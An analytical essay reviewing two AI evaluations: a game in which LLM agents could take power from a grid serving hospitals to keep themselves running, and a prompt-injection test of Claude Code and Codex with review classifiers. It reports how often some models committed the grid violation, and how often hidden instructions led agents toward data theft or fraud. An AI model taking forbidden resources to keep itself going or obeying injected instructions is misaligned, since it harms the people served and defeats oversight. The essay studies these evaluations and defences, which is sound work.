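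*Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025) also found that the choice of model made a large difference to ethical conduct. Four copies of a model had to keep their power supplies above zero for 13 turns. They could draw on a limited shared battery, give power to one another, or take 10 units at a time from a grid that served hospitals and homes. The prompt called using the grid a major ethical violation.

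Mohammadi and Yavari tested 11 models at three levels of scarcity, with ten games for each combination. Behaviour differed significantly in about 84% of comparisons between two models under the same conditions. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid, while the worst models used it up to 36 times in a game that allowed at most 52 actions.

Under scarcity, each of the four agents started 2.5 units short of what it needed, and the battery held exactly enough to cover all four shortfalls. The models that behaved well by avoiding the grid still kept only about half of their agents alive, because they did not share the battery well.

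The researchers then added what they call an Ethical Self-Regulation System to two of the worst models. The system needs no extra model calls. It keeps a "cortisol" score for each agent, which rises by 10 when the agent uses the grid and falls by 1 each turn. While the score is high, the next prompt tells the agent that it feels guilty and wants to put things right. A similar score rewards cooperation with a message about satisfaction. One version also stores a written memory of each violation.

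As a control, Mohammadi and Yavari put the statements about guilt and satisfaction in the prompt from the start. The table shows grid use as a share of the agents' turns.

| Model and supplies | No layer | Statements in prompt | Self-regulation layer | Layer with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, scarce | 69% | 16% | 16% | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, moderate | 65% | 14% | 13% | 9% |
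| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ample | 47% | 5% | 9% | 7% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, scarce | 60% | 40% | 13% | 8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, moderate | 53% | 11% | 11% | 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, ample | 37% | 3% | 7% | 2% |

The layer greatly reduced violations, but the prompt alone did about as well or better in five of the six conditions. Only Qwen under scarcity clearly needed feedback tied to its own actions. Adding memory improved on the layer in every condition and beat the prompt in all but one.

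The layer has no veto and responds only after an agent has used the grid. With memory, Qwen's four agents averaged 3.9 violations per game under scarcity, with little variation between games. That is consistent with each agent using the grid once and then stopping. A single use supplied more than enough power to survive, so the layer may have prevented only repeat violations. Because using the grid was a named command, a fixed rule could have blocked it every time.

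These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the layer's effect on a model that already behaves well is unknown. Such a model would commit few violations for the layer to prevent.

### An injection test with few attacks left to stop

The same difficulty affects a test of prompt injection that Anthropic paid for and published. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested the versions of Claude Code and Codex current on 17 July 2026. The company ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. Anthropic had not seen the scenarios, and each contained hidden instructions meant to cause harm such as data theft or financial fraud.

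| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |

For GPT-5.6 Sol, these rates correspond to 137 and 42 successes in 720 attempts, a fall of 69%. The reviewer may not account for the whole fall, because the unreviewed runs used Full Access mode, which also removes Codex's sandbox.

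The base model apparently mattered more than review, because Claude models without review resisted far more attacks than GPT-5.6 Sol with review. But the comparison also involves two different products, and GPT-5.6 Sol ran at maximum reasoning effort while the Claude models ran at high effort.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about prompt injection, described Anthropic's conclusions as "big claims". The zero is certainly weak evidence that auto mode's review contributed anything. If each attack has a 0.09% chance of success, the probability that all 720 fail is

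(1 − 0.0009)⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.52.

About half of such tests would therefore show no successful attacks even if review did nothing. If review blocked 69% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, as the change of mode did for GPT-5.6 Sol, about 82% of tests would show none. We can't tell from a result of zero which of these is the case.

Pooling the three Claude models' results helps only a little. If each model faced 720 attacks in both modes, the average without review corresponds to about 2 successes in 2,160 attempts. At that rate, the chance of seeing no successes in another 2,160 attempts is about 14%. Repeated attempts at the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, which would make a run of zeros more likely. Even if every attempt were independent, it would take about 3,300 attempts without a success to show at the usual 5% level that the true rate was below 0.09%.

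The two products' review systems are also hard to compare. Auto mode scans tool results for injected instructions and warns the agent about them, so its result does not measure the veto alone. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection, which left out the protections in each company's own browser extension. It developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that is not in the results. OpenAI released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

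When a model rarely falls for an attack, a better way to test its reviewer is to show the reviewer harmful actions directly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, did this by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about the agent's surroundings. Anthropic had used some of these attacks to guide the changes, but the classifier also improved on a separate set that Anthropic never saw. It caught about half of the attacks in that set that it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.
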